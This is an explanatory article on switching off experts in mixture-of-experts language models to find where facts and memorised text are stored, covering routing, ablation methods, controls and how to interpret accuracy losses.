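# Removing experts from mixture-of-experts language models to find where knowledge and memorised text are stored

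## Mixture-of-experts models and the idea that experts store facts

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models contain hundreds or thousands of small neural networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of text. This lets developers build very large models that need comparatively little computation to run. Each expert is a separate block of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone with a copy of the model can switch one off and see what the model then gets wrong. Several research groups have used this method to look for where a model stores the facts it learned and the passages it memorised in training.

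### How an MoE layer works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Inside the model each token is a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of "The capital of France is" can take in something from the word "France". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives its standard form:

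$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector for one token, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of learned numbers, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The model adds the result to the vector it already had and passes the sum to the next layer.

An MoE model keeps the attention part and swaps the single feed-forward network for a set of experts, together with a router that selects which of them run. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer computes

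$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Each expert has the same structure as the feed-forward network above but is usually narrower. The sum runs over the $k$ experts that the router has selected for this token, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight on the output of expert $i$. The other experts do not run, which saves computation. OLMoE-1B-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its code and training data, has 6.9 billion parameters in total and uses 1.3 billion for any one token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*).

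The router multiplies $x$ by another learned matrix to get a score for each expert, then selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Most models turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. In an invented layer with four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The equation in the OLMoE paper uses the top two weights unchanged, so they add up to less than one. Other models rescale the selected weights to add up to one, which here makes them 0.73 and 0.27. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also rescales but starts from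 the sigmoid function, which converts each score separately to a number between zero and one. The same two experts would then get 0.55 and 0.45. Router weights from different models are therefore not directly comparable.

The router selects experts afresh for every token at every layer. A token that passes through OLMoE's 16 layers, with 8 of 64 experts running in each, uses 128 of the model's 1,024 experts, and the next token may use a different 128. Nobody assigns subjects to experts. The router and experts learn together by predicting text, and developers commonly add a penalty, the load-balancing loss, for sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE with such a penalty. It could blur any division of labour between experts, but much depends on how developers apply it. Bandarkar and colleagues cite evidence that experts specialise more when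 developers balance the load over the whole training batch, which lets a single document use a few experts heavily.

Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router selects, and whose output is added to that of the routed experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek used them in its DeepSeekMoE design to hold knowledge needed for every token, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn a copy of it. Developers have not settled whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their trials and left them out. The Qwen team dropped them in the models that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes, then brought one back in Qwen3.5-397B, which has 512 experts per layer according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). In removal experiments, researchers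 often leave shared experts running while they switch off routed ones, so any fact that a shared expert can supply has a good chance of surviving.

### The models in the experiments

Six openly available models account for much of the work on removing or restoring experts.

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts in the whole model |
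|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 1,024 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 (or 4) | 1,440 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1,664 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 256 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 6,144 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 5,760 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air each have one further layer, the first, with an ordinary feed-forward network. Qwen1.5-MoE has a double entry because papers count its shared experts differently. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) counts one, while *TENP* (2026), a paper on pruning, counts four. The counts probably differ because the shared block is 5,632 units wide, four times the width of a routed expert, according to the configuration in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

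Mixtral, introduced in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), has fewer and larger experts than the other models. A quarter of them run on any given token, against one in sixteen in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each has to handle a much wider range of text. Mixtral's router selects 2 of 8 experts and can form 28 different pairs in a layer, while OLMoE's router can form over four billion different sets of eight. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives this richer choice of combinations as a reason to prefer small experts. Removing one expert is also a much larger intervention in Mixtral, where it takes out an eighth of a layer's routed capacity, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it takes out less than one per cent.

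### Why experts might hold facts

The idea that experts store facts comes from research on dense models that predates the current MoE models. In a dense model, a single feed-forward network per layer processes every token. In the formula for that network, multiplying $x$ by $W_1$ compares the token's vector with each row of $W_1$ and gives a large value where the two are similar. Each match then adds the corresponding column of $W_2$ to the output. One can therefore read each hidden unit as a memory entry, with a pattern to match and a vector to add to the output when it matches. For example, a unit that responds to a vector carrying "France" and "capital" might add a vector that raises the probability of "Paris".

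Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, trace this idea to three earlier groups. Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that feed-forward layers can be read as memories. Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for individual "knowledge neurons" behind particular facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) disrupted a model's answer by adding noise to the name of the subject, then restored internal values from an undisturbed run to see which of them brought back the original answer. Restoring values from feed-forward layers in the middle of the model was especially effective. The link between facts and feed-forward layers has held up fairly well since, but the claims about more precise locations have not. Bandarkar and colleagues note that such methods often have low precision, and that the circuits behind a fact typically extend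 over many layers.

In an MoE model the experts are the feed-forward layers, so the suspicion that feed-forward layers store facts extends to them. They also hold most of the parameters. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that the MoE blocks as a whole account for about 95% of the parameters in both GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Storing facts should take many parameters, because facts are numerous and mostly cannot be worked out from one another, and adding experts does seem to help memorisation more than reasoning. But with such a large share of the parameters, the experts probably contain most of what the model has learned of any kind, including grammar and arithmetic. The 95% figure makes it likely that a given fact is stored somewhere among the experts, but it doesn't indicate how many of them store it.

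The argument that facts are stored in a small number of experts rests on routing. If the router keeps sending text about geography to the same experts, those experts are trained on geography and could come to store its facts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE specialise by domain and by vocabulary. Li and colleagues propose that, for a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is the city of", shared experts detect that the prompt concerns a capital and that Canada is a country, while routed experts retrieve candidate cities, match them to Canada and select Ottawa. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Bandarkar and colleagues, hold the opposite view, that sparsity makes a model spread its knowledge more widely and so makes facts harder to locate than in a dense model. Routing records cannot settle the question, because they show only which experts ran on a token, not what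 each one contributed to the answer.

### Facts, memorised text and general ability

Removing an expert can damage several kinds of performance, and the experiments do not all measure the same kind.

Factual recall means producing a fact that the prompt does not give, as when a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Li and colleagues measure how highly the model ranks the right answer among possible next tokens. Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank. If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. They also report HIT@10, the share of questions whose right answer ranks in the top ten, which is 1 in this example. Lu and colleagues instead compare the model's score for the true answer with its score for one false answer, using CounterFact,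 a collection of facts that Meng and colleagues assembled. One item asks where Virginia State Route 33 is located and compares the scores for "Virginia" and "Milan". This item is a lenient test of recall because the prompt itself contains the word "Virginia". Bandarkar and colleagues use the test closest to what a user would notice. The model writes a short answer, and a second model grades it if it does not match the reference word for word.

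Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word from its opening. For example, a model has memorised the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address if it can complete it when given "Four score and seven years ago". The usual measure is the exact-match rate, which is how often the model's continuation is identical to the original over a set length when it is given the first few dozen tokens of a passage. The tester has to know that the passage was in the training data, so OLMoE is convenient to test because its data is public. A model can memorise a text without being able to recall related facts, and vice versa. For example, it may be able to recite the Gettysburg Address but fail to name the year of the speech.

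General ability is what a model can do with material it has not seen in that form. GSM8K tests it with school mathematics word problems, such as working out how many loaves a baker has left after making 12 and selling 5 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and MMLU asks multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE scores 54.1% on MMLU and 80.0% on HellaSwag before any fine-tuning. Both tests offer four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a damaged model that scores no higher has lost all the ability the test can detect.

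Factual recall and general ability are hard to separate cleanly. MMLU is a standard measure of general ability, yet Bandarkar and colleagues used 150 questions from the prehistory section of its multilingual version, without the answer options, to test factual recall. A drop in MMLU score after experts are removed may therefore reflect lost facts, weaker reasoning or trouble with the question format.

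The experiments try to determine whether a single fact, such as the capital of Canada, depends on a few of the thousand or six thousand experts in the model. Switching those experts off and asking the question again seems to test this directly. If the model now fails on Canada but still answers correctly about France, and switching off an equal number of other experts does no such harm, then the model needed those experts for that fact. If the model still answers correctly about Canada, the fact may have been elsewhere all along, or the router may have selected a replacement expert that could also produce it. If the model does fail on Canada alone, the missing experts may have held the link from Canada to Ottawa, or they may have carried out an earlier step, such as marking Canada as a country, that the rest of the model needed to reach a link stored somewhere else.

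## Ways of switching an expert off

Each layer computes a weighted sum of its selected experts' outputs, so an experimenter who switches off an expert has to decide what to do with its weight. The weight can be dropped, passed to the other selected experts, or passed to a replacement. Papers call all of these methods "ablation", but the same expert can look useful under one method and harmful under another.

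A small example shows the differences. Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and for the last token of "The capital of Canada is" the router gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. It selects A and B, and the model rescales their weights to add up to one, giving 0.625 and 0.375. Suppose that at full weight the four experts would add 4, 1, 2 and 0 to the model's score for "Ottawa". The intact layer then adds 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 1 = 2.875. This calculation assumes that the experts' contributions add up, and it ignores later layers. In a real model, later layers transform this layer's output before it affects the score, so removing an expert may not change the score in proportion to what that expert contributed.

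### Setting the output to zero

The most direct method replaces A's output with zeros and leaves everything else alone. If $T$ is the set of selected experts, $d$ the one removed and $g_i$ the weight of expert $i$, the layer computes

$$y_{\text{zero}} = \sum_{i \in T,\ i \neq d} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Zeroing A leaves B's weight at 0.375 and puts nothing in A's place, so the score falls to 0.375. The layer's output changes by exactly $g_d E_d(x)$, the weighted output of the missing expert, which is 2.5 here. Zeroing therefore measures what an expert contributed to this answer, given the other experts that ran with it. It is a poor guide to how the model would perform without that expert, because in normal use the router always fills every place. Lu and colleagues define an expert's contribution this way and warn that their results hold only under the routing they observed.

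An experimenter can also zero the output and then renormalise, which means scaling up the remaining weights until they add up to one again:

$$y_{\text{renorm}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T,\ i \neq d} g_i\, E_i(x)}{\sum_{i \in T,\ i \neq d} g_i}$$

Renormalising after removing A raises B's weight from 0.375 to 1 and gives a score of 1.0. This tests whether the surviving experts would be enough if the layer kept its usual total weight, but the result mixes the loss of A with the amplification of B. If the experimenter removes B instead, zeroing lowers the score from 2.875 to 2.5, as expected when the lost expert favoured the right answer. Renormalising raises the score to 4.0 because A now has all the weight, so B appears to have been harmful.

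### Letting the router choose a replacement

Rerouting acts one step earlier. The experimenter lowers A's router score before the selection, so the router selects B and C. Their probabilities, 0.30 and 0.15, become weights of 0.667 and 0.333 after rescaling, and the score is 1.333. With $T'$ for the new selection and $g'_i$ for the new weights, the layer computes

$$y_{\text{reroute}} = \sum_{i \in T'} g'_i\, E_i(x)$$

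Half of the remaining score comes from C, which did not run in the intact model. Rerouting tests whether the model can still produce the answer using its next choice of expert. If the score barely falls, zeroing A in a separate run would help show whether A contributed little or C can do much of what A did.

Bandarkar and colleagues reroute by setting the unwanted expert's score to the lowest score in its layer. They avoid using a huge negative number because they think it would flatten the differences between the selected experts' weights in a softmax router such as Qwen3's. It would not have that effect in a model that rescales its weights. The ratio between two selected weights is $e^{z_i - z_j}$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two experts' own scores, so it does not depend on the removed expert's score. The choice does matter in a model that uses the softmax probabilities without rescaling,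 because the removed expert's score affects the total weight of the others.

Deleting an expert, as in expert pruning, removes its parameters and its entry in the router. If nothing else changes, the arithmetic for a single token is the same as for rerouting, and the score is again 1.333. But the deletion applies to every token of every text, and developers usually delete many experts at once to save memory. They want to know how well the smaller model works, and they often train it further before testing it. *MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting a quarter of OLMoE's experts, chosen for their low routing scores, cut its average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 66.6% to 50.1%. Training on another two billion tokens raised it to 64.1%. The surviving experts may have learned what the deleted ones supplied during that training, so the final score is almost no help in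 finding where the knowledge had been.

### Putting a constant in the expert's place

The method that Zhang and colleagues themselves propose replaces each pruned expert with a fixed vector, which they call a novice. The vector is the expert's mean output over the tokens in a sample of text for which the router selected it. If there are $n$ such tokens, the two steps are

$$N_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} E_d(x), \qquad y_{\text{const}} = g_d\, N_d + \sum_{i \in T,\ i \neq d} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

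The router still selects the missing expert and gives it its usual weight, so the method involves no rerouting or renormalisation in that layer. Most text has nothing to do with Canada, so suppose that A's mean output adds only 0.8 to the score for "Ottawa" before weighting. The score is then 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 = 0.875. Of the 2.5 points that A contributed, its mean output supplies 0.5 whatever the prompt, and the other 2.0 depended on A's response to this particular token.

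This seems a better comparison than zeroing for locating facts, because the constant is the same for a prompt about Canada as for one about France. Zeroing also measures the effect of losing the constant part of the expert's output, which may only have kept the layer's output in the range that later layers normally receive. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted to compress models with little loss, so they chose experts whose outputs varied little and could be approximated by a constant. OLMoE averaged 61.0% on the nine benchmarks with a quarter of its experts replaced, compared with 50.1% after plain deletion. Some of that gap must come from the choice of experts, because the two methods removed different ones. The two methods scored nearly the same on Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 72.7% and 72.5%.

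### When the weights do the damage

The model in the example rescales its weights, as Qwen3 does, but OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not. Without rescaling, A and B would have weights of 0.50 and 0.30, and the intact score would be 2.3. Zeroing A would leave a score of 0.3. Renormalising would then raise B's weight from 0.30 to 1, more than three times what the model was trained to use. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports that the selected weights in OLMoE add up to only about 0.4. Rescaling them to add up to one makes the experts' combined output at least two and a half times too large relative to the vector from earlier layers that the model adds it to.

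Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, measured how much harm this does. They compared four ways of switching off the less active half of the experts in every layer of five models, using the same experts each time. Three are the methods above: zeroing, zeroing with renormalisation, and rerouting with the model's usual weight rule. The fourth reroutes but uses the original probabilities without rescaling, which in the example gives B and C weights of 0.30 and 0.15 and a score of 0.6. The table shows each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

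| Model | Rescales weights in training | Intact | Zeroing | Zeroing, renormalised | Rerouting, usual rule | Rerouting, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | no | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | yes | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | yes | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
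| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

In each row, the method that breaks the model's own weight rule gives the worst result, as Cheng and colleagues had predicted. The same experts were available in both zeroing runs on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so missing knowledge cannot explain why perplexity was 17 in one and over 250,000 in the other.

In an even clearer test, Cheng and colleagues removed no experts and instead let OLMoE select 16 per token, twice the usual number. With its own rule for weighting the experts, the model scored 53.1% on MMLU, about the same as before. When they rescaled the weights to add up to one, it scored 24.7%, about the same as random guessing. A researcher who saw only the second score could easily have concluded that the model had lost its facts, even though every expert was still in place.

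Wrong weights can also hide a real effect. Athmaram and colleagues tried to make OLMoE write digits by raising the router scores of experts that normally handle clock times. At first this had no effect, but it also raised the total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. When they held the total at its normal level, the share of digits in the output rose from 4% to 28%.

Respecting the weight rule does not settle which method to use. Zeroing did more harm than rerouting in OLMoE and less in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In models that rescale their weights, renormalising after zeroing helped both Granite models but slightly hurt Qwen3. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned with "zero experts", placeholders with no output that let a token skip some computation. Accuracy was consistently lower when the weights of the remaining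 experts were scaled up to fill the gap. Renormalising restores the total weight but gives each surviving expert more influence than it had in the intact model.

Benchmark scores can hide such differences between methods. Cheng and colleagues switched off half of OLMoE's experts by zeroing, renormalising or rerouting, and with each method the model solved none of the GSM8K problems under strict marking. But it echoed the prompt after rerouting, repeated tokens in a loop after zeroing, and stopped too early after renormalising. None of these failures looks like the loss of one particular piece of knowledge.

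### One token or all, one expert or many

The experimenter also has to choose how widely to remove an expert. Engmann and colleagues use the narrowest scope, setting one expert's output to zero at one token in one layer. They measure how much the layer's output changes and how much worse the model predicts the next token. The two can differ because later layers may compensate for a change before it affects the prediction.

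Engmann and colleagues then removed between one and seven of the eight experts active at each token in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the five layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, or an 8% fall in the probability of the right token. In the last layer the rise was 0.431 nats, or a 35% fall. That rise came from a minority of tokens. The median rise was below 0.02 nats, but at the worst-hit 5% of positions the right token lost more than 90% of its probability. The test used ordinary Wikipedia text, where many tokens need no particular fact, so a few facts could depend heavily on the removed experts even when the average effect is small.

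Removing an expert only at the last token can miss what it contributes at earlier tokens. In "The capital of Canada is", an expert may do its work at the word "Canada", and attention may then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where removing the expert no longer affects it. Removing the expert at every token avoids this problem, but may also damage how the model processes the prompt. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an experiment in which setting an expert's weight matrices to zero disabled it wherever the router selected it. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, which was among the largest effects in the experiment. Many other words could have continued the sentence, so the result shows a change in the model's predictions more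 than the loss of a fact.

Experts in different layers are separate networks, so expert 5 in layer 10 has no special connection to expert 5 in layer 11. Removing "one expert" therefore means removing it from one layer, and an experiment across layers has to choose a set of experts. For each question, Bandarkar and colleagues switch off up to 25 experts at once, spread over most of the model's depth, and keep them off for every token.

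Removing a set of experts together can reveal knowledge that is stored redundantly. If either of two experts can supply a fact, removing one at a time has no visible effect, but removing both does. Athmaram and colleagues may have met this problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They removed one expert that the router had selected for religious text and compared the result with removing a similar expert that it had not linked to religion. The first removal lowered the probability of religious words by only 0.09 percentage points more than the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. They suggest that the model may have compensated for the missing expert. The drawback of removing a set is that a failure cannot be traced to one member. A larger set is also more likely to damage the model in general, which makes the choice of a control set more important.

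### How a removal changes routing in later layers

In the four-expert example the effect of removing A ended with its own layer. In a real model the changed output becomes part of the input to every later layer, including the routers there. Let $w_j$ be the part of a later router's matrix that scores expert $j$. If zeroing an expert takes $g_d E_d(x)$ out of that router's input, the score changes by roughly

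$$\Delta r_j \approx -\, g_d\; w_j \cdot E_d(x)$$

Switching off one expert can change which experts the routers in later layers select. Suppose an experimenter removes expert A, and two experts in a later layer, F and G, compete for the last place with scores of 1.2 and 1.0. Ignoring attention and other computation between the two layers, suppose also that A's output had been adding 0.5 to F's score and nothing to G's. Without A, F's score drops to 0.7 and the router selects G, so F is switched off too. If F held the link from Canada to Ottawa, the model fails when asked for Canada's capital, and the experimenter wrongly attributes the missing knowledge to A. The changed input can also lead a later router to select an expert that makes up for the loss of A.

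This applies to both zeroing and rerouting. Keeping the routing fixed in A's layer doesn't prevent it from changing in later layers. Hu, Hou and Li (2025), whose work Cheng and colleagues describe, judge how specialised an expert is by its influence on routing in those later layers.

Removing an expert from an earlier layer can affect more of the later routers. In OLMoE, a removal in the first layer can affect fifteen, and one in the last layer can affect none. This may partly explain why Engmann and colleagues found early removals so harmless, since later layers could correct them. But the experts' outputs were also much larger in the last layer, where removing one moved the result 41 times as far as in the first. *Geometric Routing* found the reverse pattern in a different model, with the largest average effect from removals in the first layer. This may be because it removed experts for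 every token in the prompt, which left later layers fewer intact positions to draw on, but the difference between the models could explain the contrast just as well.

To measure the effect of later routing, an experimenter can record which experts the intact model selects, force the same selections after the removal, and compare the result with a removal in which the routers select freely. The difference is due to changed selections. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes a design that swaps experts in up to three chosen layers. It fixes the selections in all three every time, including layers without a swap, so that single and combined swaps are compared under the same conditions. Routers in other layers select normally unless an experiment fixes them too, and any resulting changes count as part of the effect. Fixing later selections does not completely isolate the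 removed expert, because later experts still receive altered inputs and their routers might never have made the forced selections for those inputs.

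## What a fall in accuracy shows about where a fact is stored

When a model stops answering "Ottawa" after an expert is removed, an experimenter might claim that the expert contributed to the answer, that it was necessary for the answer, that it matters more for this fact than for others, or that its weights stored the fact. These four claims require different evidence.

### Contribution, necessity, specificity and storage

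An expert contributes to an answer if its output raises the score of the right answer on that prompt. Zeroing the output measures this. The contribution may not change the model's answer. For example, if removing the expert cuts the probability of "Ottawa" from 90% to 70%, the model still answers correctly.

If the model fails to give the correct answer once an expert is removed, the expert is necessary for that answer. This conclusion holds only for the prompts tested and the removal method used, since zeroing an expert and rerouting around it can give different results. An experimenter has to try several wordings to show that the model needs the expert for a fact and not just for one sentence.

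An expert is specific to a fact if removing it lowers the model's accuracy on that fact more than on other facts, and more than removing a comparable expert does.

An expert stores the link between Canada and Ottawa if its weights hold that information. Removing the expert cannot establish this, because it takes away everything the expert computes, including any step before or after the link that the answer depends on. Bandarkar and colleagues' method finds experts that matter for retrieving a fact, but they do not claim to know whether those experts store it. Lu and colleagues likewise say that their measurements do not identify where knowledge is stored.

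Removal gives firmer evidence against storage in a single place. If the model still gives the right answer, the remaining parts must be able to produce it. Bandarkar and colleagues asked each question in different languages with the same experts removed. GLM-4.5-Air still answered 312 of 381 questions correctly in at least one language, and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 287 of 325. Unless those were lucky guesses, the removed experts did not hold the only copy of most of these facts.

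### Redundant experts and general-purpose experts

Removing one expert at a time can miss redundant experts. If experts A and B can each supply the link from Canada to Ottawa, the experimenter will conclude that neither matters, although both store the fact. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw seems to have caused the damage.

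A backup can also stay idle until the main component fails. Mueller cites attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part) that take over when another head is missing. In an MoE model, rerouting provides a similar backup.

Exact redundancy may be rarer than the example suggests. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that components usually add to one another's effects. Suppose "Ottawa" scores 3 points higher than its nearest rival, and A and B each add 2 points to its score. Removing either one cuts the lead to 1, so the answer stays right but the score falls. Removing both puts the rival ahead by 1. An experimenter who records scores as well as right and wrong answers can therefore detect some redundancy from single removals.

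For the rest, the experimenter has to remove sets of experts together. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly 19 million possible pairs of experts, too many to test on every fact. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which removes the most important component first and then looks for the next. This would find a backup that becomes important once the main expert is removed, but it could miss A and B in the example, since removing either one alone has no effect.

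After some of their experts were removed, GLM-4.5-Air correctly answered 3.9% of the questions it had previously got wrong, and Qwen3-30B-A3B 3.4%, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues see this as a sign of redundancy. They infer that the models reached the right answers by another route, and that similar rerouting could hide the importance of removed experts when an answer stays right. The inference is plausible, but removing random experts produced almost the same rates of gain. A small disturbance may be enough to correct an answer when the model was already close to getting it right.

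General-purpose experts can cause the opposite error, where a fact seems to be stored in an expert that doesn't contain it. Suppose expert Q helps the model recognise what any question is asking for. Without Q, the model can't recall Canada's capital, even though Q stores no facts. Asking for France's capital too would reveal the mistake, because the model would also get that wrong. Removing some experts from real models does break the whole model.

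A narrower version of Q that handles only questions about capitals is harder to detect. After its removal, the model will still correctly name the author of *Hamlet*, and the damage will look specific to Canada. The experimenter therefore needs closely related questions, such as the capital of France and the currency of Canada. It also helps to ask for Ottawa in another way, for example as the city where the Canadian parliament sits. If the model fails only on that question and the original one, the expert may merely help it produce the word "Ottawa".

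### Control sets and control questions

Each of the usual controls deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of equal size | Removing this many experts breaks the model | Most of the random experts may not run on the question |
| Experts selected for another question | The selection method picks experts needed for all such questions | These experts may not run on this question either |
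| Other experts active on the same token | Removing any working expert does as much harm | The selected expert may have a larger router weight |
| Set matched for router weight | The expert matters only because the router gave it more weight | Its output may be larger before weighting |
| Unrelated facts and general benchmarks | The removal damages the model generally | Closely related facts may share a step |

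A random set of experts is a weak control because removing an inactive expert changes nothing. If the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B uses its experts evenly, an average of 1.25 experts in a random set of 20 will run on a given token, while nearly all of 20 experts chosen for their activity on the question might run. More of the random experts will run at some point in a longer question, but each for only a few tokens.

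Bandarkar and colleagues used both of the first two controls. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that each model lost.

| Experts removed | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of equal size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The sets for other questions came from the same selection method, so their small effect is good evidence that the method rarely picks experts like Q. Bandarkar and colleagues had also excluded in advance about 5% of experts, those with high weights on many questions. In informal trials, a looser exclusion rule increased the losses from both the selected sets and the sets for other questions, which is consistent with both containing more general-purpose experts. But neither control matches the sets on how active their experts were on the question being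 tested. Some of the gap between 48% and 7% could come from removing more of the experts active on that question. Removing a comparison set with the same total router weight on the question would show how much.

Comparisons within a single token avoid this problem. Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts active on a token by a given statistic, then compared the model's loss with only the highest-ranked expert removed to its loss with only the lowest-ranked removed. Both experts were active, and the token was equally difficult in both cases.

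Lu and colleagues, who restore experts' outputs instead of removing them, matched their controls even more closely. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they compared each chosen expert with the other active expert whose router weight was closest. Restoring the chosen expert improved the model's preference for the true answer over a false one by 0.459 more than restoring its match. When they scaled the two restored vectors to the same length, this advantage fell to 0.188, so more than half of it had depended on vector length, but the remainder was still clearly above zero. They could not match weights this way in Mixtral, where only one other expert is active.

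### Measuring concentration

A single removal gives one number, but concentration concerns how the damage grows with the number of experts removed. Let $S_m$ be the $m$ experts ranked most important for a fact, $C_m$ a matched set of the same size, and $R$ the share of correct answers after a removal. If $R_0$ is the intact model's score, a simple measure is

$$D(m) = [R_0 - R(S_m)] - [R_0 - R(C_m)] = R(C_m) - R(S_m)$$

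This is the recall lost by removing the top experts, minus the recall lost by removing the matched set. The invented figures below are for a model that answers every question correctly before any removal, with a separate set of experts for each fact.

| Experts removed, $m$ | Recall without the top $m$ | Recall without the matched set | $D(m)$, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 3 |
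| 5 | 82% | 97% | 15 |
| 20 | 55% | 92% | 37 |
| 100 | 20% | 70% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

If a fact depends on a few experts, $D(m)$ is large when $m$ is small. If knowledge is spread widely, $D(m)$ stays low until so many experts are missing that the whole model fails. If the top two experts in the ranking were redundant, $D(m)$ would be zero at $m = 1$ and jump at $m = 2$. $D(m)$ shrinks again at the end of the table because both removals have broken the model, so the largest removal is not the most informative.

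If the ranking behind the curve misses the important experts, a fact stored in a few experts will look as if it is spread across many. Finding a matched control also gets harder as $m$ grows. OLMoE has eight active experts per token, so if five are in the test set, only three are left for a control on the same token.

Using random sets as the control, Bandarkar and colleagues found accuracy differences of 43 points for GLM-4.5-Air, with an average of 20 experts removed, and 31 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an average of 17 removed. They report only one such difference for each model, so it is hard to tell whether removing five experts would have caused most of the fall. Engmann and colleagues varied the number of experts removed, but they tested on ordinary text and without a matched set. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the two experts with the highest weights raised the loss by 0.155 nats,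 over a third of the rise from removing seven.

### Localisation and editing in dense models

If an experiment has found where a fact is stored, that should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model knew and located each one by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues. For the feed-forward outputs around each layer, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability the restoration brought back:

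$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

They then edited the model at various layers to make it give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed to rewrite a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. They measured success by how much the edit raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the possible increase.

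Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

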